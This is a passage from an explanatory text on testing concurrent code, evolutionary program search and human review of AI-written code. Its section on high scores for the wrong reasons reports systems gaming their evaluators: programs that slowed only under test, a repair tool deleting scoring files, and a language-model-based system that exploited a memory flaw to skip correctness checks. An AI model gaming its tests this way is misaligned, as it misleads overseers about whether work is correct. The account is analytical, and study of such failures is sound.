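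In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and found much the same pattern in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Of the 200 faults they examined, 98.5% needed at most two threads. But 27.5% caused failures only when a particular hardware interrupt occurred, and 45% could not show up in the virtual machines normally used by Syzbot, the main automated testing service for the kernel. Although most needed so few threads, the faults lasted 1,258 days on average before someone fixed them, compared with 765 for kernel faults in general.

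### Searching the orders systematically

A *model checker* explores a program's behaviour by trying each choice in turn whenever more than one thread could take the next step. It records the states it has reached so that it doesn't explore them twice. If it explores every reachable state without finding a failure, the program has no failures of the kinds it checked for, at least on the input used.

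A model checker usually can't explore every state of a parallel program because of *state explosion*. Ten threads that can each be at any of ten points in their code have ten billion combinations of positions, before counting the different values in memory. Engineers therefore limit the number of threads or steps, or the running time, and the result holds only within those limits. To cover any number of threads, they need a mathematical proof, such as one in concurrent separation logic.

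*Partial-order reduction* cuts the number of orders a checker must try without missing any outcomes. If two steps in different threads use different memory, their order makes no difference, so the checker needs to try only one. Suppose two threads take ten steps each and touch shared memory only once each. Their 184,756 interleavings reduce to two cases, depending on which thread reaches the shared memory first. The reduction is much smaller if the threads share data constantly.

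*Bounded preemption* can miss faults that need many preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. Two threads of ten steps each that never have to wait for each other have only 182 interleavings with two preemptions or fewer. One preemption is enough to lose an appointment from the clinic's counter, if it comes after the first desk reads the counter and before that desk writes to it. Microsoft's testing tool CHESS tries schedules with few preemptions first, so it will miss a fault that needs more preemptions than it can reach in the time available.

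### Randomised scheduling

Testing a parallel program by flipping a coin at every step to choose the next thread works badly. If a bug appears only when one thread takes 20 steps before another takes its first, fair coin flips will produce that order about once in a million runs.

Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues used far fewer random choices in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010). Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting. At a few random moments, it gives the running thread a low priority.

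The number of these moments depends on the *depth* of the fault, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints that will trigger it. The fault that let a Mozilla thread read an empty variable has depth 1, because the thread only has to read before the other thread writes. The fault in the clinic's counter has depth 2, because each desk has to read before the other writes. To find faults of depth d, the scheduler uses d − 1 random moments. If the program has n threads and takes at most k steps in total across all threads, each run has at least a 1/(n kᵈ⁻¹) chance of triggering any particular fault of that depth.

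The clinic's two desks take six steps in total, so the chance of losing an appointment is guaranteed to be at least 1/(2 × 6), or one in twelve. The actual chance is one in three, because the appointment is lost if the scheduler interrupts the first desk between its read and its write, and two of the six possible moments for an interruption fall there.

Burckhardt and colleagues tested the scheduler on programs with known faults and compared it with stress testing (running the program repeatedly under heavy load) and with inserting random delays. These are some of the chances of finding a fault in a single run:

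| Program | Lines of code | Stress testing | Random delays | Randomised scheduler | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A work-sharing queue | 495 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| A Fourier transform | 1,200 | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Pbzip2, a file compressor | 1,978 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Part of Dryad, a distributed computing system | 16,036 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

A million stress tests of Pbzip2 never found the fault. The scheduler often did much better than its guarantee because many programs give it several chances to trigger the same fault.

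Engineers can also use the guarantee to interpret test runs that find no faults. The Dryad test had five threads and 9,631 synchronisation steps, so each run had at least one chance in about 48,000 of triggering a given fault of depth 2. By the reasoning behind the 3/n formula, about 144,000 runs without a failure would rule out that fault for the tested input with 95% confidence. Engineers can't do this calculation for ordinary stress testing, because nobody knows how likely each order of execution is.

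The guarantee is much weaker for large programs. While looking for faults of depth 1, the scheduler found a new fault in Firefox, a program of about 245,000 lines by the paper's count. The Firefox test had 12 threads and about three million relevant steps, so the guaranteed chance of finding a depth-2 fault would have been only one in 36 million. Testers also need inputs that can trigger the fault and a way to recognise the failure.

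The original scheduler runs only one thread at a time, so it generally misses failures that depend on weak memory ordering and leaves the other processors idle. *Multicore Acceleration of Priority-Based Schedulers for Concurrency Bug Detection* describes a parallel version that keeps the same guarantee and ran five times as fast on an eight-core machine.

### Replay, race detectors and safer languages

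Controlling the schedule helps with debugging too. If a tool makes all its random choices from one starting number, or *seed*, an engineer can replay a failing run by using the same seed and input. *Deterministic simulation* applies this to a whole distributed system. The program runs with a simulated clock, network and disks, and the seed determines every delay, crash and lost message. Engineers can then add logging without making the failure disappear. But the program has to get all its timing and communication from the simulator, which is difficult to arrange in software that wasn't designed for it. Engineers also learn only how the program handles the kinds of problems they thought to simulate.

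A *race detector* can find a fault even in a run that gave the right answer. It records which threads access each piece of memory and how they synchronise, then reports two conflicting accesses if nothing forced one to come before the other. If the clinic's desks update the counter without a lock, it can report the race even when the count is right. It can't report races in code that didn't run, and it will miss the double booking because every access there was under a lock. Lu and colleagues add that some races are harmless, so a programmer has to judge the reports.

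Some languages rule out data races before the program runs. Rust, which Sumner chose for Bun, normally lets a piece of data have either several readers or one writer at a time, and the compiler rejects programs that break this rule. Programmers can switch off some of the protection in sections they mark as unsafe. The compiler's checks don't stop a program from double-booking a patient or deadlocking. Lee made the same point about deadlock in 2006 when discussing Guava, a version of Java that prevented threads from sharing unsynchronised objects.

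Engineers can also check a design before anyone writes the code. In the specification language TLA+, they describe the states a system can be in and the steps it can take, and a model checker explores those states and steps. A design leaves out most of a program's detail, so the checker can cover much more of the design than it could of the program. In 2015 engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that model checking had uncovered a fault in their database DynamoDB that could lose data. Reviews and tests had missed it, and the shortest sequence that led to it took 35 steps. That fault is far more complicated than most in Lu and colleagues' sample, which suggests that short searches may be less reliable for distributed systems. Checking the design also doesn't show that the code follows it or that the engineers modelled every part of the system. A race between automated processes still contributed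 to Amazon's large outage in October 2025.

### How AI models handle parallel code

The best AI models in recent tests could write small parallel programs fairly well. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 Java problems, 43 from a concurrency textbook and 72 variations on them. A program passed if it compiled and the model checker Java Pathfinder reported no faults. On the first attempt, GPT-5 solved 77% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.1 68% and Gemini 3 Pro 66%. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

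When GPT-5 had three attempts at each problem, at least one passed for 91% of the problems. This is useful because programmers can have a model write several versions and use the checker to discard the faulty ones.

The scores measure more than skill with threads. Java Pathfinder found two deadlocks and six races in GPT-5's first attempts, along with other errors such as uncaught exceptions. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures, 15 came from the checker or its environment breaking down. Some models wrote thread-safe code but started only one thread. A program with one thread can't have a race and would otherwise have passed, so Huang and colleagues had to add a check for this.

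Programs that passed could also be wrong. Huang and colleagues read 115 of them and confirmed that 106 were correct. Four of the others passed the wrong variables, an ordinary mistake that a search for races and deadlocks won't catch.

Huang and colleagues also had to keep the programs small, limiting the number of threads and repetitions in each problem to avoid state explosion. They stopped the checker when it had gone ten times as deep as their own solution required. They argued that in a simple case like a shared counter, more threads would not bring new kinds of behaviour. The results don't show whether a coding agent can safely add a thread to a million-line program, where the relevant locks may be in files it hasn't read.

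Models have had more trouble checking parallel code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could identify properties of programs, including freedom from data races. Averaged over five properties, Mistral Large 3 was right about roughly 98% of the programs that had the property but only about half of those that didn't. If half of all programs were faulty, about 96% of its warnings would be right, but about a third of the programs it approved would be faulty. Most models were much worse at detecting violations in programs of 101 to 400 lines than in shorter ones, and even 400 lines is tiny by industrial standards.

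These faults are also hard to repair. Of the 57 Mozilla faults that Lu and colleagues studied, 17 had at least one faulty patch before the final one. Of the 23 faulty patches, 12 introduced new faults unrelated to concurrency, five introduced new concurrency faults, and six only made the original failure rarer. Programmers fixed 19 of the 31 deadlocks in the wider sample by changing the code so that it no longer acquired one of the locks or other resources. In some cases they knew that this could introduce a different concurrency fault, but accepted the risk because they expected it would rarely cause trouble.

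*An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses an AI model to repair concurrency bugs in Java programs. A detector runs the program's operations in many different orders until it finds a fault. Another component identifies the reads and writes that could have contributed and removes the unrelated code, and the model writes a patch from what is left. The process repeats until the detector finds no more faults or the tool reaches its limit on attempts. Li and colleagues report that removing the unrelated code cut the model's input by over 90% and improved repair accuracy by 14%, and that the tool repaired more faults than earlier tools.

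A patch that only makes a failure rarer could pass this process, because the detector might stop before finding the failure again. An engineer could test the patch more thoroughly by replaying the exact order that caused the original failure, then running a randomised scheduler long enough to rule out other faults of the same depth.

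## Programs produced by evolutionary search

In *evolutionary search*, a computer starts with a population of candidate programs, often random ones, then runs and scores each one. It discards the low scorers and makes new candidates from the rest, either by changing a small part of a program at random (*mutation*) or by joining part of one program to part of another (*recombination*). It then scores the new population and repeats the process, often for thousands of generations.

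The scoring rule, called the *fitness function*, has to give partial credit. Almost no random program does the whole job, so if only complete success counted, every early candidate would score zero and the computer would have no basis for choosing between them. A program gains no advantage from readable code, or from any good behaviour that the fitness function doesn't measure.

### Hillis's sorting networks

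Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, used evolution to look for short *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two particular positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. To sort three names, for example, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, worked on networks for sixteen items, which people had been trying to shorten since the 1960s:

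| Network for sixteen items | Steps |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, first method | 65 |
| Hillis, with evolving tests | 61 |

Hillis gave each network between 60 and 120 steps. Most of the best human designs began with the same 32 steps, so he started his networks with those and filled in the rest at random. He scored each network by the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted correctly. The better half of the 65,536 networks produced the next generation, mating only with near neighbours on a grid. After as many as 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps, no better than the design from 1962.

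He found that the population tended to settle on a few decent networks and stop improving. Most of the tests had also become so easy that good networks and slightly better ones both passed them. For example, the three-name network without its last step still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of three zeros and ones, failing only on 1, 1, 0. Four tests chosen at random would miss that fault 59% of the time.

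Hillis therefore bred the tests too. He called this second population parasites, and each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists. It scored a point for each list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. In the three-name example, groups containing 1, 1, 0 would multiply until the networks without the last step had died out. In the Web of Stories interview *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, Hillis compared the population to a climber stuck on a small hill, and said the evolving tests made the hill collapse. With parasites, he got a network of 61 steps, one more than Green's.

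### What Hillis verified

Sorting networks are unusually easy to verify. Sixteen different items can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but a network that sorts all 65,536 lists of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen items, so testing those lists is enough to prove it correct. Suppose a network puts a larger number ahead of a smaller one for some input. If every number in that input at least as large as the larger one is replaced with 1, and every other number with 0, the network will put a 1 ahead of a 0. Any network that fails on some input therefore also fails on at least one list of zeros and ones.

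Hillis pointed out that this exhaustive test was possible, but he did not report running it on the 61-step network. The scores that guided the search came from small samples. He printed a diagram of the network, so readers could run the exhaustive test themselves.

The sorters in Hillis's paper began with 32 steps taken from human designs, which is more than half the length of the final network. Popular accounts make the experiment sound more like creation from nothing than it was. *Out of Control*, for example, says the sorters began as random instructions.

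In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but "couldn't tell you a story" about why those instructions sorted numbers. Each step in a sorting network is trivial to understand, but Hillis couldn't explain why the steps worked together, as a human designer normally could.

In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, Hillis (1996) trusted his evolved sorting programs because he had tested them. He extended the argument to a program that flies an aeroplane. Passengers already trust a human pilot, he argued, whose brain also came from evolution and which nobody understands. He had much less confidence in the aeroplane, which engineers had designed. The comparison leaves out test coverage. A 16-input sorting network has 65,536 cases to test, while an aeroplane can meet far more situations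 than anyone could test. Airlines also have long experience of human pilots, whose brains work in broadly similar ways, but no such experience of a newly evolved program.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

A sorting network gives the same result on any computer that runs it correctly. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Adrian Thompson, in the mid-1990s, bred circuits that could depend on the hardware itself. He used a chip that a computer can rewire, and scored each circuit by running it on the chip instead of in a simulation.

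The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and no clock. These limits made the task hard because each cell reacted within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted about 200,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit's wiring. Thompson started with 50 random strings and played each circuit ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone. The score was essentially the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier score, based only on whether the output counted as on or off, had failed because it gave too little partial credit. The experiment took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

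Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. He could hold 68 of the 100 constant without affecting the circuit. Some of the other 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic interference. An engineer who simplified the circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed those cells and made it work worse.

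Engineers normally prevent such effects by restricting how components can interact. Thompson explained that they do this because nobody could design a circuit while keeping track of every electrical influence between its parts. He had removed these restrictions, and the circuit used far fewer components than he thought a human design would need.

Thompson's evolved circuits could depend on conditions nobody had written down. Taubes reported in the *Discover* article *Evolving A Conscious Machine* that the circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if Thompson loaded them onto another chip of the same type. One circuit failed during a public demonstration because Thompson had slightly changed the program on the attached computer.

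Thompson himself reported milder problems with the tone circuit. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range to which the chip was exposed during evolution, and made brief errors outside it. When he moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit scored within 0.1% of perfect. He expected trouble on a different chip, but did not report trying one. He proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages to add the missing requirements to the fitness function, though he acknowledged that he couldn't include every combination.

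Thompson had a wiring diagram to study, but trained neural networks have no source code that explains what they do. A training program adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour until it makes fewer mistakes on its examples. In the Web of Stories interview, Hillis said that people know in principle how such networks recognise objects, but would struggle to explain how one recognises any particular object. He compared this with a roundworm whose few hundred neurons biologists have completely mapped without being able to explain how they work together. Engineers can still test a neural network statistically. The AI models that write software are also neural networks, but the code they write is ordinary text, which engineers can read and test without understanding the model.

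### High scores for the wrong reasons

Evolution can also exploit mistakes in the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 examples from researchers. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by scoring them on their average speed over ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is a quick way to cover ground. To fix this, Sims had to let the creatures fall before he started measuring.

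In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a ship. A cable catches the aircraft, and the software controls how hard the brakes pull on the cable. The fitness function penalised large forces, which could injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. Almost immediately, Feldt got programs with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator treated a dangerously violent stop as a perfectly gentle one.

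In another example, programs passed a test by behaving differently during it. Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy faster. After each mutation, he ran the program in a test environment and removed it if its copying had sped up. But the test environment always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly everywhere else.

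Ofria changed the test inputs to match the ones in the main environment. Programs then evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast successive generations copied themselves. The programs' behavior evolved without any intent to deceive him, because any program that happened to copy slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere left more descendants.

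Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from more than 90, so the collection can't show how often evolutionary search exploits a flawed score. It also excludes any cases that nobody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and Sims could watch his creatures falling over, but a program that exploited a small gap in a large test suite would be much harder to spot.

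### GenProg and Kali

GenProg, a tool that Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses evolution to repair programs. An engineer supplies a faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the fault, and other tests that pass. GenProg concentrates on the code that runs during the failing test. It deletes statements there, or inserts or swaps in statements from elsewhere in the program. This can work because a programmer who forgot a check in one place may have written the same check in another. The more tests a changed program passes, the better its chance of producing offspring.

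In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 faults in real C programs, at an average cost of about $8 each. They counted a fault as repaired if the patched program passed its tests, but GenProg could pass the tests without fixing the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial in which the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in order, so GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list. In another trial, the score depended on how closely the output matched some stored files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the test software then gave every candidate a perfect score.

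In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's reported repairs of 55 faults. Some of the original test scripts had checked only whether a program exited without reporting an error. When Qi and colleagues also checked the program's output, GenProg had patches that passed the tests for only 18 of the faults, and correct patches for two.

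Most of GenProg's patches amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Qi and colleagues showed that the evolutionary search had contributed little. They built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg, since deleting code is occasionally the right repair.

A repair tool can make a program pass its test suite by deleting the feature that causes a failure. For example, if a clinic's program crashes whenever a patient has no telephone number, the tool can stop it from printing telephone numbers. The patch will pass unless another test checks that the numbers appear.

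The reanalysis mainly shows that the tests were too weak to guide a search. Recent AI models seem to do better, though the studies aren't directly comparable. METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed their tests, while GenProg produced no correct patch for 16 of the 18 faults where its patches passed. A language model is trained on many real repairs, so it can propose a sensible patch before any test has run.

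### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. The model proposes changes to the better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with high scores return to the pool of programs. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of hundreds of lines with thousands of samples.

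One early result was a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 total to 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a method for complex numbers that needs 48, which it describes as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

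AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving a program that searched for multiplication methods. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this took 15 mutations. Nobody has to understand the search program to trust the method it found. Each of the 16 numbers in the result should contain certain products of the original numbers and no others, so a checker can expand the method algebraically and compare its 4,096 coefficients with the correct values. If they all match, the method works for every pair of matrices.

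Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them, improved on several and fell short on some. They usually had it evolve search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. They acknowledged that the programs were hard to interpret, even though a language model had written them, but they could still study and check the mathematical objects the programs found.

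A program meant to work for every size of a problem is harder to check, because the evaluator can test only some sizes. Georgiev and colleagues faced this with the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. An AI system called Deep Think then proved that the construction worked beyond the cases tested, and another, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that the proof assistant Lean could check.

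Researchers have since built similar systems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used one based on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. The Zarankiewicz problem is to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without creating certain forbidden patterns. It suits evolutionary search because a computer can check a finished grid exactly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system and compares it with two open-source rivals on equal budgets. It compares the system with AlphaEvolve using only AlphaEvolve's published results, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

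Evolving software for practical use is riskier than searching for a grid. An evaluator for encryption code, for instance, will usually run the code on only a sample of inputs, so the result has the same weaknesses as any other program checked by testing. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the general point that an evaluator's approval is strong evidence only if the evaluator is reliable.

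Evolutionary search that uses language models can still exploit flaws in the evaluator. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolution to speed up code for graphics processors, and claimed that the code often ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of these results were wrong. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

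Even an evaluator with no programming mistakes can accept a wrong result. Suppose a mathematician wants a curve that stays above zero everywhere, and the evaluator checks it at a thousand points. A curve that dips below zero between two of those points will pass. If dipping improves the score, the evolutionary search will tend to produce such a curve. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the winning result with a stricter test that wasn't used in the search, preferably one that covers every case.

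### Does evolution suit engineering?

Tommaso Toffoli, a computer engineer, argued in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (2000) that people expected too much of artificial evolution because they had misunderstood natural evolution. He pointed out that natural evolution didn't have to produce a fast animal. Cheetahs became fast, but their ancestors might have survived by becoming stealthier instead. An engineer's customer wants a particular product and can't use a brilliant solution to some other problem.

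Toffoli illustrated the difficulty with a camera. If the fitness function checks only whether a device takes pictures, a half-built camera scores zero and evolution has nothing to improve. An engineer could reward each step towards a camera, such as a working lens and then a shutter, but choosing the steps requires knowing a lot about building cameras. Evolution is useful only if writing the fitness function takes much less knowledge and effort than designing the product.

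He thought natural evolution moved fastest when species changed each other's circumstances, as when trees grow taller to escape one another's shade. Hillis's parasites worked similarly, making the tests harder as the networks improved. But Hillis could let the tests change freely because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. Evolving tests for a camera would still require a way to decide whether a picture was good.

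AlphaEvolve partly meets Toffoli's objection, because its language model's suggestions draw on much human-written code and are far from blind. How much work remains depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues could usually prepare a mathematical problem, which already had a clear measure of success, within a few hours. For the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), working out the specification became a large part of the job. They spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before they could guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

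In an interview quoted in *Out of Control*, Hillis said that engineering and evolution were the only known ways to make extremely complicated things, and that evolution would make the more complex ones. Successful evolved programs and circuits have mostly been small so far. Hillis's best network had 61 steps, Thompson's circuit needed only 32 cells, and AlphaEvolve's programs run to hundreds of lines. Evolutionary search has to score thousands of candidates or more, which is much easier for a short program with a precise goal than for an entire operating system.

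Hillis later gave a reason to keep dividing large systems into parts. In 1996 he had argued that engineering copes badly with complexity and that the brain is probably not neatly partitioned. But in *Nature*, a 2016 Web of Stories interview, he said that nature works much more like an engineer than people suppose. He thought it develops modules whose insides can change quickly while the interfaces between them change slowly. Otherwise, he argued, evolution would have had to try far too many combinations of genes to produce anything complicated.

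Hillis made this argument informally and gave no measurements to support it. If he was right, evolving larger programs may require modules much like those Parnas recommended, and engineers would probably have to encourage them deliberately. Thompson's circuit had no modules, which he found unsurprising because nothing in his encoding favoured them.

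## Who reviews code that machines write

In a *code review*, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. The reviewer can notice problems that no test covers. For example, a reviewer of the clinic's sorting program might see that it discards repeated entries and ask what happens when two patients are named Anna Berg.

Reviewers also learn how the program works, so more than one person can repair it later, and they share responsibility for the changes they approve. When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied reviews at Microsoft in 2013, developers said they mainly wanted to find defects, but only about one in seven comments were about them. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were about twice as common.

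### How much code a person can inspect

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s. About four people studied the code separately, then met to go through it at roughly 150 lines an hour. Fagan advised holding at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours. In one program of about 4,400 lines, inspections of the design and code found 82% of the errors discovered before the acceptance test.

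Most companies now use lighter reviews, in which one or two people read a change at their own desks. In a 2006 study of 2,500 such reviews at Cisco, reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases. The company that ran the study sold code review software. Simpler code may also explain part of the result, since people read it faster and it may contain fewer faults.

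These speeds allow a rough comparison between how much code a developer produces and how much a colleague can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured production at a mid-sized software company before and after it pushed its engineers to use AI. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026.

| Code for one person to read once | At 150 lines an hour | At 450 lines an hour |
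|---|---|---|
| One developer's month, early 2025 | 35 hours | 12 hours |
| One developer's month, April 2026 | 83 hours | 28 hours |
| The Rust version of Bun, about a million lines | 6,667 hours | 2,222 hours |

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median developer surveyed at a different and much larger company spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, or about 26 to 43 hours a month. At Fagan's speed, that is roughly enough to inspect one developer's output from early 2025, but only a third to a half of the output from April 2026. At the faster speed, it is still about enough for the April 2026 output, so people in such a company could read everything once, but not at the speed that Fagan's inspectors needed.

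Coding agents can exceed even the faster speed. Sumner's agents ported Bun in 11 days. Inspecting the result in the same time, at 150 lines an hour for four hours a day, would have taken about 150 people.

*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, treats review as a queue. If changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog keeps growing, and allowing a longer queue only delays the problem. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. In such a queue, some pull requests go out of date before anyone reads them, and their contributors lose interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors to limit the inflow. A company that wants the extra code can't do that, so it has to find more reviewers, have them read faster, or let some changes through without human review.

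### A company that set out to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied used more reviewers, but it kept up mainly by letting changes skip careful human review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

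The study used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design because early adopters of AI had already been far more productive than other developers, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22 over the same months. Subtracting the colleagues' increase of two from the developer's increase of six leaves four pull requests attributed to AI. The design is staggered because developers started using AI in different months. The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' did.

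The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the larger part built up with use. They are more confident that there was a gain than about its size, because two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them statistically insignificant.

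The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. If the reviewers had been at their limit before and had kept to the same pace, the unread pile would have grown each month by 1.6 times the old monthly volume. Instead the company changed how it reviewed:

- The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
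- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests as before without comment. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing to add. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

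Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge. In 2026, they took at least 73 hours. The same measure for all merged pull requests rose during 2025 and then came back down, because more of them skipped careful review.

The difference-in-differences design supports the estimate of output but not these findings about review. The researchers could estimate output by comparing developers who adopted AI at different times, but for review they had only a single company-wide trend. They could describe how review changed as the code accumulated, but couldn't rule out other causes.

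### Why steady revert rates are weak evidence

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reversed, or *reverted*, an earlier change fell slightly. If less careful review were letting more faults through, that share might have risen. They describe the share of pull requests that engineers merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality, because the review process that decides what to merge had changed.

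The number of reverted changes can grow even when their share of pull requests stays the same. At a 2% revert rate, users may run into 20 bad changes from 1,000 pull requests and 62 from 3,100. At the company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but pull requests per developer rose faster.

Engineers can revert a change only after someone has noticed a failure and traced it to that change. Often they write a fix and leave the change in place. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6 times, more than any other type of pull request. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. But they found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

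Some faults also take longer to surface than the study lasted. The concurrency faults that Gong and colleagues examined in the Linux kernel remained there for more than three years on average, while the company's records end ten months after the mandate. The data are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a slow accumulation of rare faults would look much the same in them as no change.

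He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. The company had unlimited AI budgets, many new code repositories and a public target. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. The change in review may not be typical either. For example, a bank that requires a human to approve every change would probably get a longer review queue rather than less human review.

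### Agents' pull requests in open source

In open-source projects, by contrast, human review of agent-written code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests written by agents on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of those that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual figure for pull requests written by people. Maintainers seem to have trusted agents too readily at first, then treated their work more like anyone else's.

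This doesn't contradict the company's experience, because the two studies covered different pull requests. He et al. counted everyone's pull requests at one company, where AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. Agarwal et al. counted only agents' pull requests across many public projects, which had less reason than the company to accept them.

For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets independent review more often than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that researchers could defend either choice.

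The researchers then collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, had AI models label a sample of 3,100, and used the labels to build a theory of how agents affect review. Its main claim is that agents can make software better or worse depending on the team's expertise and how it organises review. This is plausible, but the theory is based on opinions and still needs testing.

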